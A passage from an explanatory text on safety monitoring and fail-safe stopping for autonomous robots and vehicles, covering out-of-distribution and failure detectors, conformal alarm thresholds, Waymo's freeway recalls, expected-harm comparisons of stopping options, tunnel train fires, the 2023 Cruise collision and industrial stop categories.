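Dario and colleagues built a simple version. For each training image they calculated the brightness, colour saturation, entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are) and amount of edges. They fitted a curve to the spread of each property and cut off the extremes, for example the most extreme 1%. The monitor rejects a new image if any of its four values falls outside the remaining range. A delivery robot with this monitor would probably react to glare, because a dazzled camera produces unusually bright pictures. It would be unlikely to react to a goat on the pavement, because a picture of a goat can have ordinary brightness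 and edges. Researchers call a change in how things look, such as glare, a covariate shift, and a change in what is there, such as the goat, a semantic shift. Detecting a semantic shift takes a method that can interpret the picture's content.

One way to get such a method is to use the robot's own neural network. Each layer of the network turns the picture into a list of numbers, called features, and the later layers tend to reflect content more than individual pixels. The designers record the features of the training images and measure how far the features of a new image lie from them. A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance:

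d = √[(z − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (z − μ)]

Here *z* is the list of features for the new image, *μ* is the average over the training images, and *Σ* describes how much the features vary and how they vary together. With a single feature, *d* is the number of standard deviations from the average. If a feature averages 10 with a standard deviation of 2, a value of 16 is at distance 3. With many features, the formula gives most weight to differences in directions where the training images hardly vary.

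This method may miss a strange scene if the network gives it ordinary features. If the network mistakes still water for pavement, for example, the two will have similar features and the distance will be small. The method can also raise alarms over ordinary pictures that the network has misread. Dario and colleagues therefore reserve the name "out-of-distribution" for monitors that look only at the input, and group any that use the network's features or outputs with the monitors that predict failure. Most other researchers call both kinds out-of-distribution detectors, so the label covers quite different designs.

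### Predicting failure

A robot can handle an unfamiliar input and still fail on a familiar one. The delivery robot might cross pink pavement for the first time without trouble, then catch a wheel on an ordinary kerb. Some monitors therefore try to predict failures directly. They can use the network's confidence score, disagreement between several networks, or inconsistencies over time, such as a runway that goes undetected for one frame and is then detected again.

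To build a monitor for the landing software, Dario and colleagues ran the trained network on its training images and kept the numbers from its last layer only where it had found the runway correctly. They sorted these numbers into groups and put the smallest possible box around each group. The monitor rejects the network's result for a new image if the numbers fall outside every box.

In robots that learn whole movements, failures develop over several seconds. A robot told to "put the cup on the shelf" may close its gripper just beside the cup, then move its arm smoothly to the shelf with the gripper empty. A detector that judged each camera image separately could miss this. The software that turns camera images into movements is called a policy, and a policy that also takes instructions in ordinary language is called a vision-language-action model.

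*Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu et al., 2025) presents FAIL-Detect, a detector trained only on successful runs. At each moment, it reduces the policy's inputs and outputs to a single score and compares that score with a limit that changes during the task, because a score that is normal while the arm is reaching may be abnormal while it is lifting. In the paper's experiments, FAIL-Detect was faster and more accurate than earlier detectors. SAFE (Gu et al., 2025) uses the internal features of a vision-language-action model to estimate how likely a task is to fail. Gu and colleagues trained it on successes and failures, then tested it on new tasks with three such models, in simulation and on real robots. It still worked on the new tasks, which suggests that the features contain some general information about failure.

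The two designs suit different robots. FAIL-Detect needs no examples of failure, but it may raise an alarm over something new and harmless. SAFE can learn to tell harmless novelty from failure, but someone has to let the robot fail many times first, which is acceptable when the robot is handling cups and much less so when it is a car.

Designers of a failure detector have to measure how many failures it catches, how many successful runs it interrupts, and how early it gives a warning. A detector that reacts only when the cup hits the floor would make few mistakes, but its warning would come too late to prevent the failure. The delivery robot travels at 1.5 m/s. If it takes half a second to process an alarm and one second to brake, it covers 1.5 m before it stops, so an alarm at the water's edge would not keep it out of the water. Earlier alarms are based on less evidence, so more of them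 will be false.

### The landing experiment

The landing experiment used synthetic images made with Google Earth Studio. Dario and colleagues found that only 64% of the original training images came from aircraft positions that the ODD allowed. They discarded the rest and trained a small object-detection network on 6,410 of the remaining images. They then tested it on 2,212 images, each showing one of 79 other runways. It made an error on 20% of them under a strict standard, which required the box it drew to match the true one by at least 70% rather than the usual 50%.

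The published results give the share of all images in each category. Converted into rates, they look like this:

| Monitor | Errors caught | Correct results rejected | Share of rejections that were errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct check of position and attitude | 23% | 20% | 22% |
| Out-of-distribution detector | 20% | 19% | 21% |
| Failure predictor | 20% | 8% | 38% |
| All three | 48% | 39% | 24% |

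The last column shows that only the failure predictor was clearly better than chance. The network was wrong on 20% of all images, so a monitor that rejected images at random would be right about 20% of the time when it rejected one. The direct check and the out-of-distribution detector did hardly better. Dario and colleagues stress that the monitors complement each other, since the combination caught far more errors than any one of them. But random monitors would also catch different errors from one another, so this gain is weak evidence that each monitor detects something distinctive.

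The comparison is unfair to the direct check, however, which is not meant to predict errors. It rejected about a fifth of the images because the aircraft was outside the permitted range of positions, although the network found the runway in most of them. Those rejections were correct under the principle that a robot should operate only where it has been cleared. "False alarm" can therefore mean two things in this field: an alarm while the stated conditions hold, or an alarm when the software would have worked anyway. A monitor can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

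The clearest differences between the monitors came from a second test, in which the researchers damaged the images with glare, two kinds of blur, fog and electronic noise, at three strengths each. The recorded position and attitude stayed the same, so the direct check could not detect the damage. Under the heaviest noise, the network was wrong on 82% of images, so it was reasonable for the out-of-distribution detector to reject every image. The failure predictor caught only 6% of the errors. In the thickest fog, the network was wrong on 29% of images. The out-of-distribution detector caught 96% of these errors but also rejected 94% of the correct results. With one kind of blur at medium strength, the two monitors together caught only 29% of the errors.

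The failure predictor did badly because the noise had disrupted the numbers it used from the network. Dario and colleagues recommend screening inputs first and using the failure predictor only on those that pass. They conclude that all these monitors still reject too many good results for safety-critical use.

### Setting the alarm threshold

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it passes a threshold. FAIL-Detect and SAFE both use conformal calibration to set that threshold from recorded data.

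Suppose the delivery robot's maker records the highest score on each of 199 ordinary deliveries and will accept a false alarm on 5% of such deliveries. It sorts the scores from lowest to highest and sets the threshold at the 190th. If the next delivery takes place under the same conditions, its highest score is equally likely to take any of the 200 possible ranks. That score exceeds the threshold only if it ranks in the top ten, which has a chance of 10 in 200, or 5%. In general, with *n* recordings and an accepted false-alarm rate of *α*, the threshold is the score at rank (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up.

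This works for any score, however complicated the network behind it, and doesn't assume a bell curve. But this means that even a random number would satisfy the guarantee, though it would raise the alarm on 5% of deliveries whether they went well or badly. The guarantee limits false alarms but doesn't limit how many failures are missed. It also holds only on average over all the sets of recordings the maker might have collected. With one particular set of 199, the true false-alarm rate will usually be between 2% and 8%.

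A maker can instead calibrate the monitor on recorded failures to limit the share of failures it misses. This requires a good number of them, and the limit applies only to future failures that resemble those recorded.

Both versions depend on the new case being exchangeable with the recorded ones, meaning that if someone shuffled them all together, nothing would show which was new. If the maker records its deliveries in June, the low sun and wet leaves of November may raise every score, and far more than 5% of deliveries will set off the alarm. A change can also lower the scores, for example if a new camera produces smoother pictures, so that the robot misses failures it used to catch. A change may have caused extra alarms in the landing experiment. If 1% is cut off at each end for each of the four image properties, at most 8% of images like the training ones should fall outside. The detector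 rejected 19% of the undamaged test images, probably in part because they showed different runways.

The difficulty is greatest in uncleared environments because they differ from the recordings. A threshold calibrated on ordinary deliveries does not guarantee how often the alarm will sound there. The maker can recalibrate every few weeks to keep up with the seasons, but if a lens slowly clouds over and raises the scores, recalibration will raise the threshold too, and the alarm may never sound.

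### Why most alarms can be false

Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms if uncleared conditions are rare. Suppose they occur in one minute out of every 10,000, and a monitor detects 99% of those minutes and raises a false alarm in 0.1% of normal ones. In a million minutes of operation, it would detect 99 of the 100 uncleared minutes and raise about 1,000 false alarms in the 999,900 normal ones, so only about 9% of its alarms would be real.

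A fleet of 1,000 robots would have about one false alarm every minute and a real one about every ten minutes. If an operator needs two minutes to look into each alarm, the false ones would keep two people busy all the time. The greater danger is probably that operators will start to dismiss alarms without looking, because ten out of eleven are false. The fleet would also miss one uncleared minute roughly every 17 hours.

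Catching more of the uncleared minutes barely changes these proportions. Even if a monitor caught all 100, only 9% of its alarms would be real. Reducing false alarms helps much more. If they occurred in only 0.01% of normal minutes, half of all alarms would be real. But a rate that low is hard to establish. Conformal calibration needs at least 999 recorded minutes to guarantee a rate of 0.1%, and 9,999 for 0.01%. These should come from many separate trips, since one minute of a trip is usually much like the next.

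How likely an alarm is to be real also depends on the robot's surroundings. In a storm, uncleared conditions might hold in one minute out of ten, and then 99% of alarms from the same monitor would be real. The maker could tell operators how likely an alarm is to be real given the weather and the street, or lower the alarm threshold on days when uncleared conditions are likely.

### Waymo on closed freeway lanes

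Waymo began offering the public freeway rides in its driverless taxis in November 2025, and within six months some of the cars had driven into roadworks. *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (NHTSA, 2026), which Waymo filed with the US road safety regulator, describes the incidents. In Phoenix, once on 11 April and five times on 19 April, cars drove past ramp closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its handling of closures. Then, on 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes where work was under way. The Washington Times (2026) quoted a passenger, Elliot Slade, who said the car "started freaking out as we got closer to the merge".

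Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and on 8 June it decided to recall 3,871 cars. The filing lists two possible causes, joined by "and/or": the driving system failed to recognise the construction zone, or it gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway. Only the first is a failure to notice. In the second, the car detects the cones but wrongly drives between them to avoid something else. The filing does not give the number of events each cause explains.

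To fix the problem, Waymo began installing new software on 16 June that was meant to recognise construction zones better, give them higher priority, and slow the car when it detected that the car might be in one. Waymo also changed how it identified planned roadworks and let its remote staff help more when a car entered a construction zone. Its cars began returning to freeways on 25 June.

*Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the later recall notice, quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). The three cars on 9 November still drove into lanes marked off with cones.

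California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which licenses driverless cars in the state, based its response on two events. Three Waymo cars had entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another had tried to pass a police "traffic break" on Interstate 280 in San Francisco. Potter's *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents* dates these to 5 and 6 November. But KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’*, published on 17 November, places both in the previous week. That fits the recall notice, which lists a three-car event on 9 November. If that event was the Burlingame closure, the later date is probably right, and the cars entered the closure after the update that should have made this less likely.

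In a traffic break, one or more police cars turn on their lights and weave slowly across all the lanes to hold back traffic, usually so that someone can clear debris or an accident ahead. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*, recalls being confused by the manoeuvre at first but staying behind the police, as nearly any driver would. The Waymo car tried to overtake them. According to Rivers, it moved briefly onto the shoulder before the police blocked it. Potter describes an officer swerving in front of it to slow it down.

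The DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways starting 11 November, and the order became public on 17 November. A spokesman, Jonathan Groveman, told KQED that the operations posed "an imminent hazard to public safety" because the cars kept entering zones where people were working, despite the restrictions and corrections after the May incidents. Waymo then suspended freeway rides in its other markets, Phoenix, Miami and Austin. It continued rides on surface streets and kept testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

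On 19 November Waymo filed two recalls, each covering 4,488 cars. The first concerned closed freeway lanes and had no remedy yet beyond keeping the cars off freeways. The second concerned intersections where a person directs traffic, and Waymo had finished updating the cars to fix that problem on 6 November. It followed a collision in which a car obeyed an officer's signals until something temporarily blocked its view of the officer, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026). The same article mentions a federal inquiry into Waymo cars that passed stopped school buses, mostly after an update intended to prevent it.

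Waymo said that none of the closed-lane events had caused a collision or an injury, and Potter quotes the company calling them "largely isolated incidents". According to Paoletto (2026), in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, the company said it was working with the DMV to resume freeway driving and had paused elsewhere to "evaluate our performance". It also pointed to its general record, claiming 95% fewer serious crashes and 82% fewer crashes that cause injuries than human drivers. In June it had claimed a 13-fold reduction in crashes with serious injuries or worse, or about 92%, over more than 170 million miles, according to TNW's *Waymo issues its sixth recall after robotaxis drove into highway construction zones*.

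These figures are a serious argument for letting the cars drive in general, but they are weak evidence of how the cars handle closed lanes. They are averages over all of Waymo's driving, and closed freeway lanes can account for only a tiny part of it. A car could be twenty times safer than a human driver overall and still be worse than one around roadworks. None of the closed-lane events ended in a crash, so they do not appear in crash statistics. Before the cars may return, the DMV requires Waymo to show that they can reliably detect and respond to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards on the road.

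### Monitors that fail together

The freeways where this happened were on Waymo's map of permitted roads. But that map records a past decision, and a lane can stop being cleared when a road worker puts down the first cone. No robotaxi is cleared for a lane that is closed to everyone, whatever its ODD says about roadworks in general. The car's position is still inside the permitted area, though, and if the weather and its speed are also within their limits, as they may well be, the car would pass every direct check in the delivery robot's specification.

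The other kinds of monitor might not have helped either, because both would probably have treated the situation as normal. Cones and closure signs are common on American freeways, so an out-of-distribution detector is unlikely to flag images of them. A failure predictor detects signs that the car is driving badly, and a car can drive smoothly along a closed lane until it reaches a digger.

Part of the June remedy has a similar weakness. The new software slows the car when it detects that the car may be in a construction zone. It therefore doesn't slow the car in zones it fails to recognise, where the car most needs the safeguard. The failure predictor in the landing experiment had the same problem, because the noise that misled the network also disrupted the numbers the predictor used.

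A monitor that shares failures with the software it checks can catch far fewer of that software's errors than its own test score suggests. Suppose the driving software fails to recognise 1% of closed lanes, and the monitor also misses 1%. If the two fail independently, both miss the same lane once in 10,000 closures. If half of the monitor's misses have the same cause as the software's, such as cones that the cameras cannot pick out against a bright background, both miss the same lane about once in 200 closures. The monitor still scores 99% when tested alone, so only a test of the two together would reveal the difference.

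An independent monitor needs evidence that does not pass through the same cameras and network. One source is a road authority's list of closures, which could have revealed the Phoenix zones because they were planned in advance. But lists go out of date, and work crews do not always follow the plan. Transmitters on cones or work vehicles would report where the closure really is, as long as crews use them. Other cars in the fleet can also provide evidence. Three cars entered the closure near Burlingame, and Waymo could have withdrawn its clearance for that stretch after the first one if somebody had noticed. None of these sources would cover a traffic break, which police improvise within minutes without cones or signs, so the car has to recognise police behaviour or a remote operator has to be watching.

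A maker with two independent monitors must also choose how to combine them. Suppose each has the error rates from the earlier example. If the alarm sounds when either monitor detects something, the fleet misses one uncleared minute in 10,000, but only 5% of its alarms are real. If both must agree, 99% of alarms are real, but the fleet misses about one uncleared minute in 50. A maker might accept an alarm from either monitor for a mild response, such as slowing down, and require both to agree before the car stops in a live lane.

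## Choosing between carrying on slowly, leaving, stopping and shutting down

When a monitor raises an alarm, the robot can carry on slowly, leave, stop or shut down. Stopping is the usual default, but a robot that stops wherever it is may put itself and the people around it in more danger. Brettin and colleagues argue that stopping a vehicle without analysing its surroundings should not count as a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it ends well. Designers therefore need a way to compare the options.

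### Comparing expected harm

Every option has a risk while the robot is moving and another for as long as it stays where it ends up. The expected harm is

*H* = *M* + *r* × *T*

where *M* is the risk of the manoeuvre, *r* is the risk per minute in the end position, and *T* is the number of minutes until someone clears the robot away or it can safely set off again.

Suppose that a car on a motorway develops a sensor fault. It can stop in its lane, pull over to the hard shoulder, or drive slowly to the next exit. The figures below are illustrative and count expected collisions:

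| Option | Risk of getting there | Risk per minute there | Total for a 2-minute wait | Total for 30 minutes | Total for 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop in lane | Negligible | 0.0001 | 0.0002 | 0.0030 | 0.0060 |
| Shoulder | 0.0002 | 0.00001 | 0.00022 | 0.0005 | 0.0008 |
| Drive slowly to the exit | 0.0006 in all | Included | 0.0006 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |

If the wait is 30 minutes, stopping on the shoulder is best, and stopping in the lane is six times as dangerous as that. If the wait is longer than 40 minutes, taking the exit is best. Stopping in the lane is best only if the car will be gone in about two minutes, for example because a sensor needs to restart.

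The shoulder is the best choice for any wait between about two and 40 minutes, so a rough forecast of the wait is enough. Errors in the other figures can matter more. If the fault makes the drive to the exit three times as risky, the shoulder remains best for waits of up to 160 minutes. If the shoulder is narrow and standing there is four times as risky, the exit is better for any wait over ten minutes. Real figures of this kind are scarce. In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin compare similar options for a remote operator, but they don't put numbers on the risks and warn that real measurements could change how the options rank.

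The formula should use the average wait, which can be much longer than the typical one. If a recovery crew reaches nine cars out of ten in 20 minutes, but the tenth waits five hours because of a storm, the average is 48 minutes. The exit is then slightly better on average, although the shoulder is better for nine cars out of ten. A car that can check for storms beforehand should use a separate estimate for stormy days.

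Counting collisions also treats them all as equally harmful. A lorry hitting a stationary car at 90 km/h does far more harm than a scrape at the bottom of an exit ramp, so a maker should weight each collision by the injuries it is likely to cause. Weighting them this way would strengthen the case against stopping in the lane.

It is usually better to reach a good place before stopping than to stop and move later. Kröger and Brettin describe three ways moving a stopped car on a motorway could make matters worse. The remote operator could lose the connection partway, the fault could make the car swerve into a faster lane, or the movement could confuse drivers who expected the car to stay where it was.

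### How often the robot stops

A stop that is acceptable once a year may not be acceptable every day. In *Minimal risk condition for safety assurance of automated driving systems*, Gyllenhammar, Brännström and colleagues (2021) treat the minimal risk condition as a way to keep a vehicle within its ODD. According to Kröger and Brettin's summary, they judge whether such a condition is acceptable by how often the vehicle performs the manoeuvre, how risky the end position is, and how fast someone resolves the situation. The formula above includes the last two factors. To include frequency, the maker multiplies the harm of each stop by the number of stops.

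If each car in a fleet of 1,000 drives for ten hours a day, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 0.1% of minutes, the fleet makes 600 unnecessary stops a day. Under the illustrative figures, that would lead to a collision roughly every three days if every car reached the shoulder and waited there for 30 minutes, and almost two a day if every car stopped in its lane.

Halving the number of false alarms would halve the harm in both cases. Halving the wait would reduce the harm nearly as much for stops in the lane, but by only 30% for stops on the shoulder, because much of the risk comes from driving to the shoulder. A maker that studied each stop separately could therefore improve the stopping places and recovery times without noticing that its cars stop too often. But it can't simply make the monitor less sensitive, because the cars would then miss more of the conditions they are not cleared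 for.

### The usual order of stopping places

Gyllenhammar and colleagues also call for hierarchies of minimal risk conditions, so that a vehicle with a fault has a next-best option. Smith, whose distinction between attainable and expected conditions came up earlier, had made a similar proposal, according to the Stanford Center for Internet and Society. On a road, the usual order is as follows:

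| Stopping place | When to rule it out |
|---|---|
| Parking area | It is too far for the remaining power or sensing, or the way there is not cleared |
| Hard shoulder | There is none, something blocks it, or the car cannot check that it is empty |
| Edge of the lane | The car cannot steer reliably, or would tempt others to squeeze past where there is no room |
| In the lane | The car can still move and is on a railway crossing or somewhere similarly dangerous |

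An early statement of this order is the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium's *Minimal Risk Condition Behaviors* (2019), which divides stops into "park vehicle" and "stop-in-path". Parking outside the traffic lanes is preferred, but most of the document describes when a vehicle should stop in its path instead. In some cases the vehicle cannot go on, because an axle has broken or a tree is blocking both the road and the shoulder. In others, moving on would be possible but unwise, as when several sensors meant to back each other up give conflicting readings. The document also covers a swarm of insects blinding many sensors at once, when a deliberate stop is better than letting the car coast until it hits something.

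One of the consortium's cases shows why the order can't be a simple list of preferences. A car has lost its main power supply and is running on its reserve in stop-and-go traffic. It is trying to reach the shoulder, but the other cars leave no gap. If it keeps trying, the reserve may run out. The consortium leaves it to standards bodies to decide when a vehicle should give up trying to park, but says the vehicle must always be able to make a controlled stop. This implies that the car should stop trying to reach the shoulder when its reserve falls to the amount it needs for braking.

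The UN guidance proposal does not set an order for these options either. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the driving requirements specify when a vehicle must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it gets there or where it ends up.

Makers can also choose a response based on what the car can still do. The driverless taxi company Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, sorted faults into five "degraded states", which appear in an investigation report that Cruise (2024) filed with California's utilities regulator. In the mildest state, the car finishes its shift. In the second, it completes its trip under stricter limits and returns to base. In the third, it pulls over to the side of the road. In the fourth, it slows gradually while steering away from intersections, and in the fifth, it stops quickly in its lane. This gives engineers a specific response to test for each fault. But the states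 cover faults in the car, not dangers outside it, and a car with no faults can still misunderstand what is happening around it.

### Carrying on slowly

Slowing down gives a robot more time to react, and halving its speed cuts its braking distance to about a quarter, so it is a good response when the robot can't see as far as usual. It helps much less when the surroundings themselves are dangerous. For example, the Waymo taxi that floodwater swept into Salado Creek had entered the water at reduced speed. On a motorway, a slow vehicle is also a hazard to the faster traffic behind it.

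Carrying on can be right for a few seconds, even outside the clearance. Suppose a delivery robot's laser fails halfway across a road, about 5 m from the far kerb, which is slightly further than its cameras can reliably see. At 1 m/s the robot would reach the kerb in five seconds, but if it stopped, an operator might need two minutes to investigate the alarm and move it. Stopping would be safer only if driving with poor vision were more than 24 times as dangerous, per second, as standing in the road. The robot should therefore finish crossing and halt on the pavement. The maker can write this exception into the clearance beforehand, so that the robot doesn't have to override its clearance.

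### A train on fire in a tunnel

A simple rule such as "if in doubt, stop" can work badly, as it did on railways in one of the places where it mattered most.

In 1972 the dining car of the *Kitaguni*, a night train from Osaka to Aomori, caught fire inside Japan's Hokuriku Tunnel, which is almost 14 km long. Passengers reported the fire at about 1:10 a.m. The conductor arranged an emergency stop, and three minutes later the train stopped in the tunnel. Thirty people died of carbon monoxide poisoning and 714 were injured, according to the Failure Knowledge Database, a Japanese collection of accident studies. Critics blamed the poor fireproofing and the regulations, which required crews to stop a burning train even in a tunnel.

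The rule was a sensible response to an accident at Mikawashima ten years earlier. Before that accident, the railway's policy had been not to stop trains unless absolutely necessary. The new rule was to stop them after any accident, whatever its scale. The Failure Knowledge Database still recommends stopping traffic first and assessing the scale of the accident afterwards, though it acknowledges that this policy made the Hokuriku fire worse. In 1969 another night train had caught fire in the same tunnel. Its driver kept going until the train was outside, and nobody was hurt.

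But "drive out of the tunnel" is not a reliable rule either. The Channel Tunnel had this policy in 1996, when a fire broke out on a shuttle carrying lorries, but the train stopped inside the tunnel. The passenger coach was opposite a door to the service tunnel, yet dense smoke kept the passengers from escaping for 25 minutes, according to Hope in *Railway Gazette*. The safety authority found that the fire had grown from about 1.5 MW before the train entered the tunnel to 10 MW by the time it stopped, and that smoke then moved forward over the coach, IFSEC Global reported. The Independent reported that the inquiry wanted the operator to abandon the drive-through policy.

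Later stops in the Channel Tunnel went better. In August 2006 a burning shuttle made a controlled stop 20.5 km from the British entrance, and all 34 people got out unhurt, according to *Report 37/2007* (2007) by Britain's Rail Accident Investigation Branch (RAIB). Another shuttle lost power and stopped past the second of two areas built to contain fires, but all 42 people aboard still reached the service tunnel within 15 minutes, according to RAIB's *Fire on board a freight shuttle in the Channel Tunnel*.

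These cases fit the expected-harm comparison, but with two changes. First, the wait runs until people are out of danger, not until somebody removes the train, so a service tunnel a few steps away can make it reasonable to stop. Second, the risk per minute can rise during the wait. If it doubles every three minutes, it reaches 32 times its starting level after a quarter of an hour, so a few more minutes' delay in getting people out can add more risk than the whole wait before it. The risk of moving also grows, because a train that tries to leave may lose power on the way.

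Simple rules can also contradict each other. When a JR Hokkaido train caught fire in a tunnel, the company's manual required trains to leave tunnels in an emergency and stop somewhere safe. It also required drivers to stop immediately when a light warned of overheating, although the light did not necessarily mean there was a fire, according to Mass Transit's *Sapporo*. A robot could have the same problem if one rule required it to halt after any sensor fault and another prohibited it from halting on a crossing. Its designers have to decide in advance which rule takes priority.

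### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023 a Cruise taxi with nobody inside stopped after hitting a pedestrian in San Francisco and then dragged her along the road while trying to pull over. Cruise commissioned a report from the law firm Quinn Emanuel on how the company had dealt with regulators, and another from the engineering consultancy Exponent on the technical causes.

A human driver in the next lane hit the pedestrian first, throwing her into the taxi's path. The taxi struck her at 18.6 mph (about 30 km/h) and stopped 1.8 seconds after the impact. It stayed still for less than a tenth of a second, then moved forward about 20 feet (6 m), at up to 7.7 mph, with the pedestrian underneath.

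Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The taxi's software chose its response to a collision based on its estimate of where the impact had been. Just before the impact, the taxi's own body blocked most of the laser sensors' view of the pedestrian, and they detected only a raised leg. The software wrongly placed her at the taxi's side. The taxi would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but after a side collision it was supposed to move to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but the map had the edge of the lane wrong, so the software did not treat the spot as a stopping place.

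The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software detected them only briefly and never identified them. The taxi finally stopped because the software treated a mismatch between its wheel speeds as a fault. Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have known there had been an impact and would not have driven on without investigating.

*Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) adds that Cruise's remote staff connected to the taxi within about five seconds, when it was already pulling over. It might otherwise have continued for up to 100 feet. Koopman suggests that strong criticism of earlier robotaxis for blocking traffic could lead designers to such a response. The paper recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after a collision, and not move until it has established where every nearby pedestrian is, including any underneath it.

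The expected-harm comparison supports this advice. Even at the illustrative motorway rate, standing in the lane for ten minutes adds only 0.001 expected collisions. If moving the car would injure anybody underneath it about as badly as a collision would, waiting is safer whenever the chance that someone is there exceeds one in 1,000. After a car has hit something it can't identify, its sensors could rarely establish that the chance is lower than that. The collision rate should be lower on a city street with a 25 mph limit, which makes the case for waiting stronger.

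Cruise recalled the software on 950 vehicles. According to Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), the problem could occur after a collision with a pedestrian who was low on the ground in the car's path, and with the updated software the taxi would have remained stationary. The update corrects the response to one kind of collision, while Koopman's recommendation is broader and seems safer because it does not depend on the car correctly classifying the next unusual collision. Federal regulators were also investigating whether Cruise's cars were cautious enough around pedestrians in general, and NHTSA noted that the recall concerned the cars' behaviour after a collision.

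Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met regulators the next day. Cruise played or tried to play a full video at those meetings, but connection problems probably prevented some officials from seeing it properly, and nobody from Cruise pointed out the dragging. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude at Cruise, but found no evidence that the company intended to mislead regulators. It interviewed Cruise's staff and contractors but not the regulators, so its conclusion about intent is less certain than the technical timeline, which comes from the taxi's recorded data. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October.

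### When leaving is wrong

Leaving makes sense only if the way out is safer than staying. A car that has driven between cones into a closed lane might have to drive past workers who are on foot to get out. A system cleared only for motorways could reach a junction it isn't cleared for if it takes the exit, so the exit helps only if there is somewhere to stop before the junction.

The robot must also be able to locate itself. Suppose the delivery robot loses satellite positioning and can no longer match its camera images to the map. It can still estimate its position by counting wheel turns, but may drift 2 cm sideways for every metre it travels. If the robot is 60 cm wide and starts in the middle of a 2 m pavement, it has 70 cm to spare on each side, so it could be over the kerb after 35 m. It might reasonably move a few metres to clear a doorway, but it shouldn't try to drive back to base.

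An accurate position is not enough if the map is wrong, as it was for the Cruise taxi. A robot that has stopped somewhere that seems harmless should therefore not move just because of a disagreement with its map.

### When shutting down is wrong

A car that shuts down completely on a dark shoulder loses its hazard lights, which raises its risk per minute.

Keeping the communication link on can matter just as much. After the Cruise collision, emergency workers used the taxi's link to ask remote staff to keep the taxi in place while the workers freed the pedestrian. If the taxi had shut down completely, the workers could not have reached the staff that way.

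Brakes that need power to hold can let a car roll down a slope if they lose it, so the Automated Driving Behaviors Consortium expects vehicles to have a way to stay in place without power. Passengers also need to be able to get out if they press an emergency stop button because of a fire in the cabin, a case the consortium's document discusses. Kröger and Brettin suggest "smart" door locks, among other improvements, based on their analysis of stopping scenarios.

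A full shutdown is right when water has got into the electronics, or when someone has to reach under the robot. Otherwise, cutting power only to the motors is usually better, because the lights, radio and doors keep working, unless the robot would fall, as a drone or a walking robot might.

### A decision procedure

A robot can't work out every risk from scratch in the second after an alarm. Its designers can do most of the comparison beforehand and give it four questions to answer in order:

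1. **Is there immediate danger?** If somebody may be underneath or touching the robot, it stays still until a person has checked. If staying is about to hurt someone, as on a railway crossing or in rising water, it takes the shortest safe way out, even through conditions it isn't cleared for. If people are aboard and there is a fire, it stops where they can escape.
2. **Can the robot still sense and steer?** If it can't, it brakes where it is while it still has the power to do so, and keeps its lights and radio on. If it has lost only some of its abilities, it considers only the places it can reach with the rest.
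3. **Is a better place within reach?** The robot goes through the stopping places from best to worst. A place is within reach only if the robot knows where it is, the way there is cleared, and it will have enough power left for a controlled stop. An exception such as finishing a road crossing has to be in the clearance already.
4. **How soon will help come?** If several places remain, the robot compares them using the expected wait. A short wait favours the nearest place, and a long one can justify driving further.

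The order matters because the answer to an early question can rule out an option that would otherwise look best later. The Cruise taxi, for example, looked for a better place to stop before it had established that nobody was underneath it. The early questions also need the fastest answers. A car may have a fraction of a second to decide whether to brake, but it can spend a minute finding out when a recovery truck will arrive.

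Sometimes neither staying nor moving is safe, for example if a person is under a car stopped on a railway crossing. Kröger and Brettin expect that remote operators will occasionally have to choose between an unacceptable position and an unacceptable manoeuvre, and they note that this could raise legal problems. A maker can prepare for the railway crossing case by agreeing with the railway on how to stop the trains.

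The robot should go through the questions again whenever conditions change. A shoulder that was safe in light traffic may not be safe at rush hour, and a recovery truck that was ten minutes away may get stuck in the queue behind the stopped car.

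## Building a stop that works when it is needed

The Cruise taxi's brakes worked, but its software chose the wrong response. A robot can also correctly decide to stop and then fail to do so because its computer has frozen, a cable has come loose or the road is icy. Makers of factory machines have dealt with this problem for decades, and much of their vocabulary also applies to robots on streets.

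### Stop categories

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, has three categories of stop. They differ in when the actuators (the motors and other parts that move the machine) lose power:

| Category | Power to the actuators | What a delivery robot would do |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cut at once | The motors go dead and springs clamp the brakes shut |
| 1 | Kept on until the machine has stopped, then cut | The robot brakes along its planned path, and a relay then disconnects the motors |
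| 2 | Kept on throughout | The robot brakes, and the motors hold it still |

In a category 0 stop, each joint of a robot arm brakes as fast as it can, so the arm can leave its programmed path, according to Universal Robots' *Glossary*. The company uses this stop when one of its arms exceeds a safety limit or has a fault in the safety-related part of its control system. The stop is crude, but it doesn't need a working controller. In a category 1 stop, the arm stays on its path and loses power once it is still.

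Staying in control can matter more than stopping quickly. A mill that rolls cold metal holds the sheet under high tension, and a sudden loss of power could break the sheet. Control Design's *how machines stop in emergency situations* explains that a category 1 stop reduces the tension gradually. OSHA, the US workplace safety regulator, describes a category 2 stop as a "monitored standstill" for robots that share space with workers. The robot can resume quickly because its motors still have power, but its sensors have to keep checking for people.

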